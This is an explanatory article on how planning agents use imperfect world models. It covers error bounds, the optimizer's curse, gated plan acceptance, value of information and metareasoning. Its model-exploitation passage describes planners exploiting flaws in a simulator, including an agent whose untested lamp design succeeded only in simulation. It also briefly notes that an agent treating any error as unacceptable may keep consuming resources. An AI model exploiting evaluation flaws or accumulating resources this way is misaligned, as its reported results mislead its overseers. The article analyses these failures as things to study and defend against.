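MuZero still simulates a sequence of hidden states. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, propose skipping this step too. They study agents that write machine-learning programs, which can take hours to run. Some recent agents save time by asking a language model to predict how two programs would perform, then running only the one likely to do better. A *World Reward Model* instead takes the task and the programs as input and directly outputs the probability that each program would do best.

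Lee and colleagues' main theorem is that the best possible rule for choosing the winner directly is at least as accurate as any rule that predicts the run first. A predicted run is calculated from the task and the programs, so it adds no information about which program will win. The theorem does not apply if the agent gathers new evidence, for example by training a program on part of the data. It also compares ideal rules rather than networks of a given size, and Lee and colleagues accept that working through the steps of a run may help a real network get closer to the ideal.

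Predicting irrelevant details can also lead an agent to choose the worse action. Suppose one program succeeds 80% of the time and another 30%. Each run also produces ten irrelevant yes-or-no log entries, which are "yes" 10% of the time for the first program and 90% for the second. A very restricted model, which has to use a single rate for all eleven items, learns (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 ≈ 0.16 for the first program and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 ≈ 0.85 for the second. An agent that uses these rates as predictions of success will always pick the second program, which is worse. The restriction is artificial, but irrelevant details also use up capacity in Grimm and colleagues' small models.

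Lee and colleagues trained a network with about 9 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of programs that had already been run. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. Its accuracy was 71.5% on pairs in which neither program had appeared in the training data. Three programming agents that used it finished their tasks 4.4 to 7.5 times faster on average, and their mean scores rose or stayed within 0.01 of the originals.

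The accuracy comparison doesn't show how much skipping the prediction helped, because the network had trained on results from the same 26 tasks and the general-purpose models had not. A probability of winning also leaves out by how much one program beats the other. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one program always scores 0.6, while the other scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second wins more often, but its average score is 0.31. They define a version that predicts expected scores instead, but the network they trained predicts the winner.

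### The vase in the corridor

In all these experiments, the reward stays the same and covers everything the experimenters care about. Suppose both of the delivery robot's corridors are now always passable, so the trip is worth 9 points by the short corridor and 7 by the long one. A vase stands in the short corridor, and the robot will knock it over if it goes that way, but the collision won't delay or damage the robot.

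One model records the robot's position and whether the vase is intact, while a smaller model records only the position. Under the delivery reward, each policy has the same value in both models because the vase never affects that reward. The models are therefore equivalent in the sense of *Proper Value Equivalence*. The table shows what happens if someone then adds a 5-point penalty for breaking the vase.

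| Model | Goal | Short corridor | Long corridor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With vase | Delivery only | 9 | 7 | vase broken |
| Without vase | Delivery only | 9 | 7 | vase broken |
| With vase | Delivery, with penalty | 4 | 7 | vase intact |
| Without vase | Delivery, with penalty | 9 | 7 | vase broken |

The first row shows that including the vase in the model is not enough to protect it. The robot predicts that the vase will break and goes ahead, because its goal gives it no reason not to. But a robot with the smaller model cannot avoid the vase on purpose, even when its goal is to keep the vase intact, because its model does not distinguish states where the vase is broken from states where it is not. This is the hardest case of ontology identification, since no method of translation can find something that the model does not contain.

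The smaller model could be retrained on the new reward. The robot would learn about the penalty only by breaking vases, but after breaking a few it might learn that taking the short corridor earns 5 points less than before. It would then avoid that corridor without representing the vase, and would keep avoiding it after someone moved the vase to the long corridor.

### When future goals are unknown

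If an agent will only ever have one goal, and its designers have stated that goal completely, it loses nothing by leaving out anything that does not affect it. A game-playing program is close to this case, but an office robot is not, because people will give it new tasks and have preferences they never thought to mention.

Value equivalence offers a partial remedy. The designers could add a function to V that equals 1 when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken. The model must then predict correctly whether each action will break the vase, even though the reward still doesn't depend on it. Designers can therefore specify what a model must keep track of without deciding how much each thing is worth. But they have to think of the vase first, and a building contains many other things that someone might care about. If they added every possible function, they would again be requiring the true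 model, which an agent smaller than its world generally cannot hold. Wentworth's theorem about memory leads to a similar difficulty, because a regulator that might face any of a wide enough range of decisions has to store its full beliefs about the system.

Natural latents suggest a way to choose what to represent without a complete list of what matters. Observers can see from many angles and at many times whether the vase is intact, so they are likely to have a concept for it and may later state a goal in terms of it. A model that kept such widely visible facts would probably cover many everyday requests. It would miss facts that matter but leave few traces, such as whether the letter the robot is carrying is confidential. Nobody has shown that the approach works in a realistic agent.

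The robot could also store its raw camera recordings and build a more detailed model when a new goal arrives. However, storage and computation limit how much an agent can keep, and the new model would come too late to protect a vase that the robot had already broken.

A richer model also gives people a chance to correct a goal before the agent acts on it. MIRI argues that world models should be made of parts people can understand. If the robot's plan comes with a prediction that the vase will break, a supervisor can stop the robot even though nobody included vases in the goal. The supervisor couldn't spot the problem from a predicted score of 9 alone.

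## How much prediction error can a planner tolerate?

A model that represents the right things can still predict them inaccurately. The extraction theorems show that an agent that acts well must have an accurate model. A designer usually needs the reverse, a guarantee that a model with a known error will lead to good decisions. The basic result of this kind is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in their work on exploration. The lemma bounds the error in a model's estimate of a policy's total reward when the model is slightly wrong about every step.

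### The simulation lemma

Suppose an agent acts for H steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its model predicts the rewards correctly, but for any state and action it may misplace up to a fraction ε of the probability over next states. If a robot gets through a door 90% of the time and its model predicts 89%, the error is 0.01. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each next state, so small differences can add up. Differences of 0.001 on each of 100 next states give an error of 0.05.

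Fix a policy, and let Vₖ(s) be the reward it really earns on average from state s with k steps to go. Let V̂ₖ(s) be the model's prediction of that number. Each is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. The immediate rewards cancel when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves

Vₖ(s) − V̂ₖ(s) = Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] Vₖ₋₁(s′) + Σ P̂(s′) [Vₖ₋₁(s′) − V̂ₖ₋₁(s′)]

where both sums run over the next states s′. The sum on the left is the error that this step adds. Only k − 1 rewards remain after it, so two next states can differ in value by at most k − 1, and misplacing a share ε of the probability changes the average by at most (k − 1)ε. The sum on the right is an average of the errors from later steps, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If Dₖ is the largest possible error with k steps to go, then

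Dₖ ≤ (k − 1)ε + Dₖ₋₁

With one step to go, only a known reward remains, so D₁ = 0. It follows that D₂ ≤ ε, D₃ ≤ 3ε, D₄ ≤ 6ε, and in general

D_H ≤ (1 + 2 + … + (H − 1))ε = ½H(H − 1)ε

For ε = 0.01 and H = 10, the bound is ½ × 10 × 9 × 0.01 = 0.45, out of a possible total reward of 10. For H = 50, it is ½ × 50 × 49 × 0.01 = 12.25 out of 50. A plan five times as long can have about 27 times the error, because it contains more steps that can go wrong and each early mistake affects more later rewards.

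At a horizon of about 200 steps, the bound reaches the whole possible reward and guarantees nothing. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to a flaw in the derivation. It lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, even if that probability was already in the wrong place, so the total can exceed 100%. They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions over states still overlap. The overlap shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − ε per step, which gives the bound

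H − (1 − (1 − ε)^H) / ε

| Horizon H | Largest possible reward | Original bound, ε = 0.01 | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 50 | 12.25 | 10.50 |
| 200 | 200 | 199 | 113.4 |

No general bound can be lower, because Lobel and Parr describe a case where the error equals this one. In the true world, the agent earns 1 point at every step, but the model predicts a 1% chance at each step of entering a state where the agent receives no more points. Over 50 steps, the agent earns 50 points, while the model predicts about 39.5.

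These bounds concern the value of one policy, but a planner must choose between policies. It may underestimate the best policy by D and overestimate the one it chooses by D, so its loss can reach 2D. For example, if one route is worth 2 points and another is worth nothing, a model that values both at 1 is off by only 1 point on each, but a planner that breaks the tie by picking the worthless route loses 2 points. Lee and colleagues add that the planner loses nothing if the true gap between the best two options is greater than 2D.

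### Why the bound is often loose

The lemma assumes that the model is as wrong as possible in every state, that all its errors push the value in the same direction, and that each one confuses the best possible future with the worst. Real errors are rarely so damaging. If the model is wrong about which side of the corridor the robot will be on, the robot can steer back, and the mistake hardly affects its total reward.

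*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that takes this into account. The bound multiplies the transition error at each step by the difference between the model's highest and lowest value estimates for possible next states, then averages over the states and actions the policy actually encounters. Suppose the robot can always recover, so these estimates never differ by more than 3 points. With ε = 0.01 and H = 50, the value error is then less than 49 × 3 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5, compared with 12.25 from the original lemma. There is no such reduction for tasks in which one slip, such as a fall down the stairs, ruins everything that follows.

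### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

In the two-corridor example, an error of 0.02 made the robot lose 0.1 points per trip, while an error of 0.18 made it lose none. Zhu and colleagues prove that this mismatch between the size of an error and the harm it does can be extreme.

Any prediction error, however small, can reverse the ranking of two actions if their values are close enough, but the loss shrinks with the error. In the corridor example, an error of 0.0002 could make the robot lose at most 0.002 points per trip.

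At the other extreme, a value-equivalent model can have the maximum transition error of 1. This happens if the lights affect neither the reward nor the robot's movements, and the model predicts the robot's position perfectly but always gets the lights wrong.

The same model can also be accurate enough for one choice but not for another. Suppose the robot currently uses a corridor that works 25% of the time. One alternative works 20% of the time, but the model predicts 30%. Another works 75% of the time. An error of 10 percentage points makes the 20% corridor look better than the current one, but it can't make the 75% corridor look worse. A designer therefore has to specify the decision before judging whether the model is accurate enough, because the error matters only relative to the difference between the options.

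### Accuracy where the agent goes

An error also matters only if the agent reaches the situation in which it occurs. Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, prove a version of the simulation lemma that makes this explicit. They had a language model manage two workers in Cairo over chat, with a budget for building as many desk lamps as possible, and then used the records to build a simulation of the job. If R_max is the highest possible score, the gap between an agent's average scores in the simulation and in reality is at most

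R_max × (the simulator's error at each step, averaged over what this agent really encounters, and summed over the steps)

A false price in a shop that the agent never visits adds nothing to this sum. For that reason, Ahmed and Khalil built the simulation around situations that the same language model had reached in the real job. Of the simulator's log entries that mention a business, 67–75% include only businesses from the real attempt. Ahmed and Khalil caution that these figures overstate how much of the simulation rests on observation. They also did not measure the simulation's errors, so the bound gives no numerical guarantee for any score.

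This is a problem for planning, because a planner looks for behaviour that differs from the behaviour that produced the data. Zhu and colleagues calculate how quickly the evidence can stop applying. If a new policy departs from a tested one with probability at most 2% at each step, the chance of at least one departure within ten steps can be close to 20%. If the new policy takes an action that the tested one never took, the model's predictions about that action can be very wrong even if its error on the old data is low.

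### Why planning makes errors worse

A planner is more likely to choose a plan if its model overestimates the plan's value. The chosen plans therefore usually do worse on average than the model predicts, even if its errors across all plans average out to zero. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*.

Suppose the robot knows one route well and correctly values it at 7.5 points. It can also consider unfamiliar routes, each actually worth 7. The model's estimate for each unfamiliar route is equally likely to be 8 or 6, independently of the others, so the estimates are right on average. The planner takes the route with the highest estimate, so it leaves the familiar route whenever the estimate for at least one unfamiliar route is 8.

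| Unfamiliar routes considered | Chance of leaving the familiar route | Average predicted value | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 7.75 | 7.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 7.88 | 7.13 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 7.98 | 7.02 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 8.00 | 7.00 |

As the planner searches more routes, the predicted result of the route it chooses improves while the actual result gets worse. A planner that considers sequences of actions has far more than ten options, and it may find one whose high prediction depends on a specific flaw in the model. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *model exploitation*. The search favours high predictions, so this can happen without any intention to cheat.

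An early version of Ahmed and Khalil's simulation produced a similar failure. An agent reached the target of five lamps by taping light strips inside card tubes. The agent had never tested this design, but it worked every time in the simulation. Ahmed and Khalil attribute this to language models' tendency to make simulated worlds too easy, and they responded by making setbacks occur at the rates they had counted in Cairo.

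More search can still help if the options really differ by more than the model's errors. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had to identify partly hidden objects in simulated buildings. When the average number of simulated futures per episode increased from 3 to 11, one agent's success rate rose from 53% to 61%. In the table above, extra search only does harm, because every unfamiliar route is worse than the familiar one.

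### Three ways to limit the damage

A planner can reduce this error by simulating only a few steps and using a separate estimate for the value of everything after them. With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps to go, simulating five steps contributes an error of at most 0.01 × (49 + 48 + 47 + 46 + 45) = 2.35, compared with 12.25 for the whole plan. Any error in the value estimate is added to this. Simulating fewer steps may be worthwhile if the estimate is based on plentiful real experience, but if it is a guess, its error just replaces the error avoided by the shorter simulation.

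Another remedy is *pessimism*, which means lowering the predicted value of a plan when the model is uncertain about it. If the robot subtracts 1 point from every unfamiliar route, none of them looks better than 7, and it stays on the route worth 7.5. But it would also reject an unfamiliar route whose value the model correctly put at 8.2. Pessimism also fails if the model assigns low uncertainty to a wrong prediction, because the planner can still exploit the error.

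Zhu and colleagues propose a gate that compares each new plan with what the agent would otherwise do. The agent adopts the plan only if

S − B − ξ > 0

Here S is the predicted advantage of the new plan, B is a bound on how far the model's errors could distort that advantage, and ξ allows for the limited number of simulations. If the plan looks better but the model's possible error is too large, the agent keeps its usual behaviour and someone tests the model on that comparison. In the example, an unfamiliar route has a predicted advantage of 0.5 and a possible error of 1, so the robot stays where it is. If the bounds hold in every state the agent might reach, using the gate at each step cannot lower its average reward.

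A useful B is hard to find. For ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the worst-case lemma allows each plan's predicted value to be off by up to 12.25, so the gate would require a predicted advantage of more than 24.5 out of 50 and reject almost everything. Tests can reduce the bound, but the number needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of tests.

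A less demanding method is to measure the model's errors on past cases where the right answer is known, and set B so that the error would exceed it in only a small share of similar cases. Zhu and colleagues can then limit the share of all decisions in which the gate accepts a harmful change. The share of accepted changes that are harmful can be much higher. If the limit is 5% of all decisions and the gate accepts changes in only 10% of them, up to half the accepted changes could be harmful. The guarantee also depends on future cases resembling the past ones, and a planner that seeks out new behaviour tends to make them differ.

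### Testing the gate

Zhu and colleagues first tested the gate in small artificial worlds with 16 states and four actions, where they could calculate the true value of every plan. Accepting every plan with a positive predicted advantage led to harmful changes in 5.1% of 11,520 cases. The gate reduced this to 0.3%. The strictest version of the gate sometimes accepted nothing when there was little test data.

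They then tested it on language models that use software tools. An agent built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B reads a request and must write a function call with the right name and arguments. A second language model, trained to predict the results of actions, proposes a revised call. The methods differ only in when they accept the revision. The figures are success rates on three sets of these tasks.

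| Rule for accepting a revision | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 69% | 65% | 56% | 63% |
| Always | 23% | 67% | 63% | 51% |
| If the predicted advantage is positive | 65% | 95% | 94% | 85% |
| If it passes the full gate | 78% | 99% | 98% | 92% |

Always trusting the world model lowered the average score from 63% to 51%, while using the gate raised it to 92%. Only the BFCL v4 score fell when the agent always trusted the model, and the other two rose slightly. With a different agent, Qwen3-8B, all three fell. Most of the gate's improvement over always trusting the model came from checking whether the predicted advantage was positive. The allowances for error added another 7 points on average. Without them, the gate lowered the agent's BFCL v4 score instead of raising it.

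The exact figures may be unreliable. They come from a preprint still under review, and the comparison gave the gate an extra source of information. The researchers calibrated it on correct answers to 20% of the requests in each collection, while the simpler rules, such as accepting a revision when the world model was confident, used fixed thresholds. The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. On API-Bank, the confidence rule accepted 99.6% of the revisions and had an 89% success rate, while accepting all of them had a 67% success rate. If both rules chose from the same revisions, as the paper states, a difference in 0.4% of the requests can't change the success rate by 22 points.

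The NexusRaven result is surprising for a similar reason. The gate can only choose between the agent's call and the revision, so a 98% success rate means both were wrong in at most 2% of requests. Yet the agent's calls failed 44% of the time and the revisions 37%. If these failures were unrelated, both would be wrong about 16% of the time, and two language models usually fail on the same requests more often than chance would predict. The artificial worlds are better evidence that the gate works, although they are much simpler.

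### Realistic images and successful actions

Closed-loop tests put a world model inside an agent that acts, observes the result and plans again. They measure whether the model's predictions help the agent succeed, so errors matter only as much as they affect its decisions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an agent proposed several plans, a video model generated images of what the agent would see under each one, and the agent used them to choose a plan.

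In the object identification task, the agent succeeded 50.3% of the time without a world model and 58.3% of the time with Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. With SVD, a model about a tenth of that size, it succeeded 61.0% of the time after SVD was trained further on recordings of actions and their results. Across the models tested, how closely the predicted view matched what the agent would really have seen after its action was a better guide to success than image quality. The agent also used the generated views as evidence about the object, so better planning accounts for only part of the gain.

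World models helped much less when a robot arm had to handle objects. The best one raised success from 44.5% to 46.5%, a difference of four episodes out of 200 that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of view. But the same model raised success from 24% to 44.7% when the agent used a weaker method of proposing actions, so how much a model helps also depends on the rest of the agent.

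In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial video generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but showed limited gains on measures specific to robots. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) concludes that visual plausibility is only a weak proxy for how useful a world model is for controlling a robot.

*ProWorld* (2026) uses a world model to estimate how often a robot policy will succeed, without running the robot. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real success rates, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other models. But estimates can correlate well with real success rates and still be too high for bad policies. According to the line fitted to an earlier version's results, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would get an estimate of about 26%. Adding recordings of failures to the training data reduced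 this to about 19%. A model trained mostly on successes is likely to overestimate bad policies, which leads to bad choices through the optimizer's curse.

### Why failures do not show what to fix

When an agent does badly, its designers have to decide whether to improve the model or the planner. Zhu and colleagues prove that the designers may never be able to determine which to improve by watching the agent fail, even if they know exactly how the planner works and what the model predicts.

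One way to divide the loss between planner and model is to ask what the same planner would have achieved with a perfect model. The gap between that result and the best possible one is the planner's share of the loss, and the rest is the model's. Suppose a robot comes to a fork with three corridors, and reaching the dock is worth 10 points. Its model predicts that all three are blocked. Its planner compares only the left and middle corridors, and goes left if they look equal, so the robot goes left every time. The left corridor really is blocked, so the robot earns nothing. The right corridor is always open.

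| Middle corridor | Result with a perfect model | Loss due to the model | Loss due to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Open 30% of the time | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Always blocked | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the middle corridor is open, a perfect model would have sent the robot down it, so the model caused the whole loss. If it is blocked, a perfect model would have changed nothing, because the planner never considers the right-hand corridor. But in every row, the robot's record shows only that it went left and found the way blocked, as its model predicted. More trips would add no information about the middle corridor, so nobody can do better than a coin toss at telling the top row from the bottom one. Any estimate of the planner's share must also be wrong by at least 5 points on average in one of those two rows.

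An unexpected failure can show that the model was wrong about the action the robot took, but not that a better model would have led to a better choice, because the planner's other options might have failed too. Designers who misjudge the cause could spend months collecting data for a model that was not the problem, or train the planner with a model that keeps giving it wrong predictions.

Sending the robot down the middle corridor a few times can resolve the question. In the artificial worlds, Zhu and colleagues built 400 pairs of cases that differed only in the effect of one untried action. They identified the cause 50.25% of the time from the existing records, no better than guessing. They identified it every time when they had enough tests of the untried actions.

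## How much detail is worth its cost?

Tests can show whether a model is good enough for a particular choice, but they take time and money, as does every other way of improving a model. At some point an agent does better to act on a rough model than to keep refining it. That point depends on how much time and money the extra detail would take and how much the decision matters.

### What a finer model costs

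The first requirement for more detail is more data. Suppose the delivery robot estimates its chance p of getting through the short corridor by counting its successes over N trips. The typical error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). If p is 0.8, the error is 0.04 after 100 trips, 0.02 after 400 and 0.01 after 1,600, so halving the error takes four times as many trips. Lucky and unlucky trips partly cancel out, so the typical imbalance between them grows only in proportion to √N. Dividing by N to get an average leaves an error proportional to 1/√N.

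A cleverer method cannot generally avoid the need for so many tests. Zhu and colleagues prove a minimum number of tests for any rule that has to tell a plan with a small advantage from one with an equally small disadvantage. A rule that may be wrong 5% of the time needs at least 17 tests if the advantage is 10% of a fixed reward, and at least 1,657 if it is 1%. Less data is enough when the world is more regular. For example, if a door follows a fixed timetable, the robot may learn the timetable in a few days and then predict the door perfectly.

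A more detailed model also needs more memory. A table of transition probabilities for 100 states and 4 actions has 100 × 100 × 4 = 40,000 entries. Recording whether one door is open doubles the number of states and quadruples the size of the table. Doing this for ten doors gives 102,400 states and about 42 billion entries, although a model that can treat the doors separately needs far fewer.

A more detailed model also takes more computation and time. A planner that compares every sequence of ten actions, with four options at each step, must simulate about a million sequences. If each simulation takes a microsecond, the planner finishes in about a second. If a more detailed model takes a millisecond per simulation, the planner needs over 17 minutes, and a door that was open when it started may have closed by then.

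Using more computation for a learned model doesn't reliably lead to better decisions. Larger networks did not always do better in Zhang and colleagues' tests of video models or in the experiments of Lewandowski and colleagues, who nonetheless describe greater capacity as a major source of progress in machine learning. Neither study measures how a world model's error falls as computation increases, so a designer can't use them to decide how much computation is enough.

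### The value of information

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. If an agent will observe a result x and then choose an action a with utility U, the value is

E[ max over a of E(U | a, x) ] − max over a of E(U | a)

The first term is the average result of choosing after seeing x, and the second is the result of choosing now, so information that could not change the choice has no value.

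Suppose a safe option yields 10, and a risky one yields either 20 or −5 with equal chance. The risky option averages 7.5, so an agent that knows nothing more should take the safe one. A test that perfectly predicted the risky option's outcome would let the agent get 20 half the time and 10 the other half. That averages 15, so the test is worth the 5 it adds over always taking the safe option.

Suppose the test gives the wrong answer with probability e. When it indicates the risky option, that option is worth 20(1 − e) − 5e = 20 − 25e. When it doesn't, the agent takes 10. The average is ½(20 − 25e) + ½ × 10 = 15 − 12.5e, so the test is worth 5 − 12.5e. This formula holds up to an error rate of 40%. Between 40% and 60%, the test is worth nothing, because the agent should take the safe option whatever the result. Above 60%, the test is useful again, because the agent can do the opposite of what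 the result indicates.

If the cost of the test follows the inverse-square pattern, say 0.02/e², the net gain is 5 − 12.5e − 0.02/e². It is greatest when 0.04/e³ = 12.5, at an error rate of about 0.15. The test then costs 0.92 and is worth 3.16. Reducing the error rate to 0.05 would raise the cost to 8, but a perfect test is worth only 5.

The best error rate changes if the payoffs increase while the cost of testing stays the same.

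| Payoffs multiplied by | Best error rate | Spending on the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.147 | 0.92 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 0.068 | 4.3 | 41 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 20 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 92 | 4,816 |

When the payoffs rise a thousandfold, the best error rate falls tenfold and spending on the test rises a hundredfold. So no single level of accuracy suits every decision. Reusing information has the same effect as raising the stakes. If the agent faces this choice 1,000 times and the answer never changes, it should spend as much on one test as it would for a single decision with payoffs 1,000 times as large.

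How fast spending should rise with the payoffs depends on the kind of test. If the agent can repeat an independent yes-or-no check and go with the majority, the error rate falls roughly exponentially with the number of checks. If reaching an error rate of e costs 0.5 × ln(1/e), for example, raising the payoffs a thousandfold increases the best amount to spend only from 1.6 to 5.1.

An agent that treats any remaining chance of error as infinitely bad will always have a reason to run another test. This becomes dangerous if better tests require more resources.

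### Deciding how long to think

An agent can also improve a decision by thinking longer. Running another simulation may reveal a consequence of the model that the agent hadn't worked out, even though it provides no new data about the world. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) treats the value of such results as a special case of the value of information.

*Metareasoning* is choosing which computations to perform and when to stop. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1960s work by James Matheson and by I. J. Good, who wanted to use it to control search in chess programs. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the standard theory, which treats each computation as an action with a cost. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and then continues to think as well as possible, minus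 the cost of that computation and the ones that follow (*Learning to select computations*, 2017).

This value is hard to calculate because it depends on every later computation. A simpler rule assumes that each computation will be the last. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, accept that this assumption is untenable in general, but their program for the board game Othello used it and soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way.

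The simple rule tends to stop simulation too early. Suppose a familiar route succeeds 70% of the time, and a new route is equally likely to have any success rate from 0 to 1. A success is worth 1 point, and each simulation of the new route subtracts 0.001 points. After s successes in n simulations, the robot's estimate for the new route is (s + 1)/(n + 2). One success raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.67, which is still below 0.7, so the first simulation has no value under the rule. But two successes in a row, which have a one-in-three chance, would raise the estimate to 0.75. If the robot runs the second simulation only when the first succeeds, it gains about 0.017 points on average from a better choice of route, and the simulations subtract an average of 0.0015.

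Hay and colleagues also prove that an agent following the best rule performs, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. If perfect information is worth 5 and each simulation costs 0.1, the agent runs at most 50 simulations on average.

Even the best rule can, in an unlucky case, use more computation than the decision is worth. Suppose a route succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability, and the robot simulates it until successes and failures differ by two. About one time in 3,300, it will still be undecided after 20 simulations. Successes and failures will then be equal, so the robot will know no more about the route than it did at the start. It can't recover the computation it has used, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it still is.

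### The regress, and bounded optimality

Metareasoning also takes time. Suppose a simulation would improve a decision by 0.5 and take time worth 0.2, but working out whether to run it would take time worth 0.4. The agent would do better to run the simulation without first working this out. Deciding whether to work it out would also take time, as would deciding whether to make that decision, and so on without end. Russell and Devika Subramanian write that deciding how to think is often harder than the original decision, and *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) describes it as always harder in the general case.

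In practice, agents end the regress at some level by using a rule that takes little computation. *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2010) found that a crude estimate of the value of information can save a lot of computation with little loss of reward. The metareasoning can also be done in advance, through training. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a method that rewards a language model for how much its written reasoning increases the log probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty per token (a word or part of a word). If the penalty for 300 tokens is 0.6, then 300 tokens of reasoning that raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 earn ln 4 − 0.6 ≈ 0.79, while 300 tokens that raise it from 0.90 to 0.95 earn about −0.55. Models trained this way learned to write less on easier problems.

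Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose judging the whole program instead of each decision. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if it runs the program

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

where L_M is the set of programs that machine M can run and V is a program's average performance across the environments E. If a computer has 8 megabytes of memory for a chess program, at least one of the programs that fit must have the best average result under tournament conditions. That program is bounded-optimal even if it plays some moves badly and never considers how long to think.

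Their main example is a machine that must read the address on each letter and sort it before the next one arrives. It can use several procedures, which differ in speed and quality. The table uses the numbers from one of their examples, but the procedures in it are hypothetical planners with coarse, medium and fine world models. A procedure scores nothing if it doesn't finish before the deadline.

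| World model | Running time | Quality | Average result if the deadline is at 6 seconds | Average result if the deadline is random, from 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |

With a random deadline, the fine model finishes in time in only 30% of cases, so its average quality is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The medium model has a higher average despite its lower quality when finished. If there is no deadline but each second carries a penalty of c, the best procedure has the highest quality minus c times its running time.

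Bounded optimality ends the agent's regress because the agent no longer has to justify its own thinking. But the designer still has to find the program, and the definition provides no method for doing so. The designer also has to know which environments the agent will face, and a program that is best on average across them may still do badly in the one that occurs.

### The least an agent must learn

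Memory and data can be treated in a similar way, by asking how little an agent needs to learn about its environment to act well enough. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, answer with *rate-distortion theory*, the mathematics of compressing data when some loss of detail is acceptable. Let M\* be the true environment, about which the agent is uncertain, and M̃ a simplified version. The rate-distortion function is

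R(D) = min I(M\*; M̃), over every M̃ for which E[d(M\*, M̃)] ≤ D

Here I is how much information the simplified model contains about the true environment, and d measures the harm done by using the model in place of the environment. R(D) is the least information an agent can hold about its environment while keeping the expected harm at or below D. Arumugam and Van Roy define d as the largest squared error in the model's value calculations, so a D of zero requires value equivalence.

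To show why an agent might leave parts of its environment out of its model, the paper describes an environment made of N separate parts, in which part n yields a reward of at most 1/n per step. With 1,000 parts, the first 100 account for 69% of the possible reward. A standard learning algorithm would still try to learn all 1,000.

Their algorithm plans on a simplified model instead. Over K episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, its expected total regret is at most

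√(Γ K R(D)) + 2KH√D

The first term is the regret the agent incurs while learning the simplified model, and Γ limits how much regret it incurs per unit of information gained. The second term is the lasting regret from leaving details out of the model. Suppose H is 10 and Γ is 100, and the agent can learn either 400 units of information with no distortion or 100 units with D = 0.0001.

| Episodes | Limit on regret, full detail | Limit on regret, simplified |
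|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,325 | 3,362 |
| 100,000 | 63,246 | 51,623 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |

The simplified model has the better guarantee up to 250,000 episodes. After that, its small loss in every episode adds up to more than the benefit of having less to learn. An agent that will use a model for longer should learn more detail, just as it should choose a better test if it will use the answer more often. The same theory also covers the problem of choosing the least harmful model that fits within a memory limit.

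The guarantee assumes that some fixed Γ holds in every episode, an assumption Arumugam and Van Roy leave for later work to prove. Their algorithm reduces what the agent has to learn, but as described it doesn't help an agent too small to represent a complete environment, because it begins each episode by drawing one from the agent's beliefs and then simplifying it.

### How people simplify a scene

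People have to plan with limited memory too. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a study later published in *Nature*, tested whether they choose what to represent by weighing its usefulness against its cost. They define the value of a simplification c as

value(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where π_c is the best plan in the simplified scene, U is how well that plan works in the real one, and |c| is the number of obstacles included. Each step in their mazes cost 1 point, so an obstacle was worth including only if ignoring it would cost more than one extra step.

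In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes with different arrangements of seven obstacles. They then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ho and colleagues calculated the value of all 128 subsets of obstacles in each maze, and found that people tended to be more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include.

A person might remember an obstacle simply because it was close to the path, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles mattered to the choice of route but were far from the best path. They asked 78 people which of two obstacles had been present, and the theory again predicted their accuracy and confidence. In another test, the obstacles were hidden until people moved a mouse over them, and while planning, people tended to reveal the ones the theory predicted they would. The researchers also used two control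 groups, one that saw the same patterns without planning a route and one that followed a marked path. After accounting for both groups' answers, they found that the theory still helped to explain what people remembered from planning.

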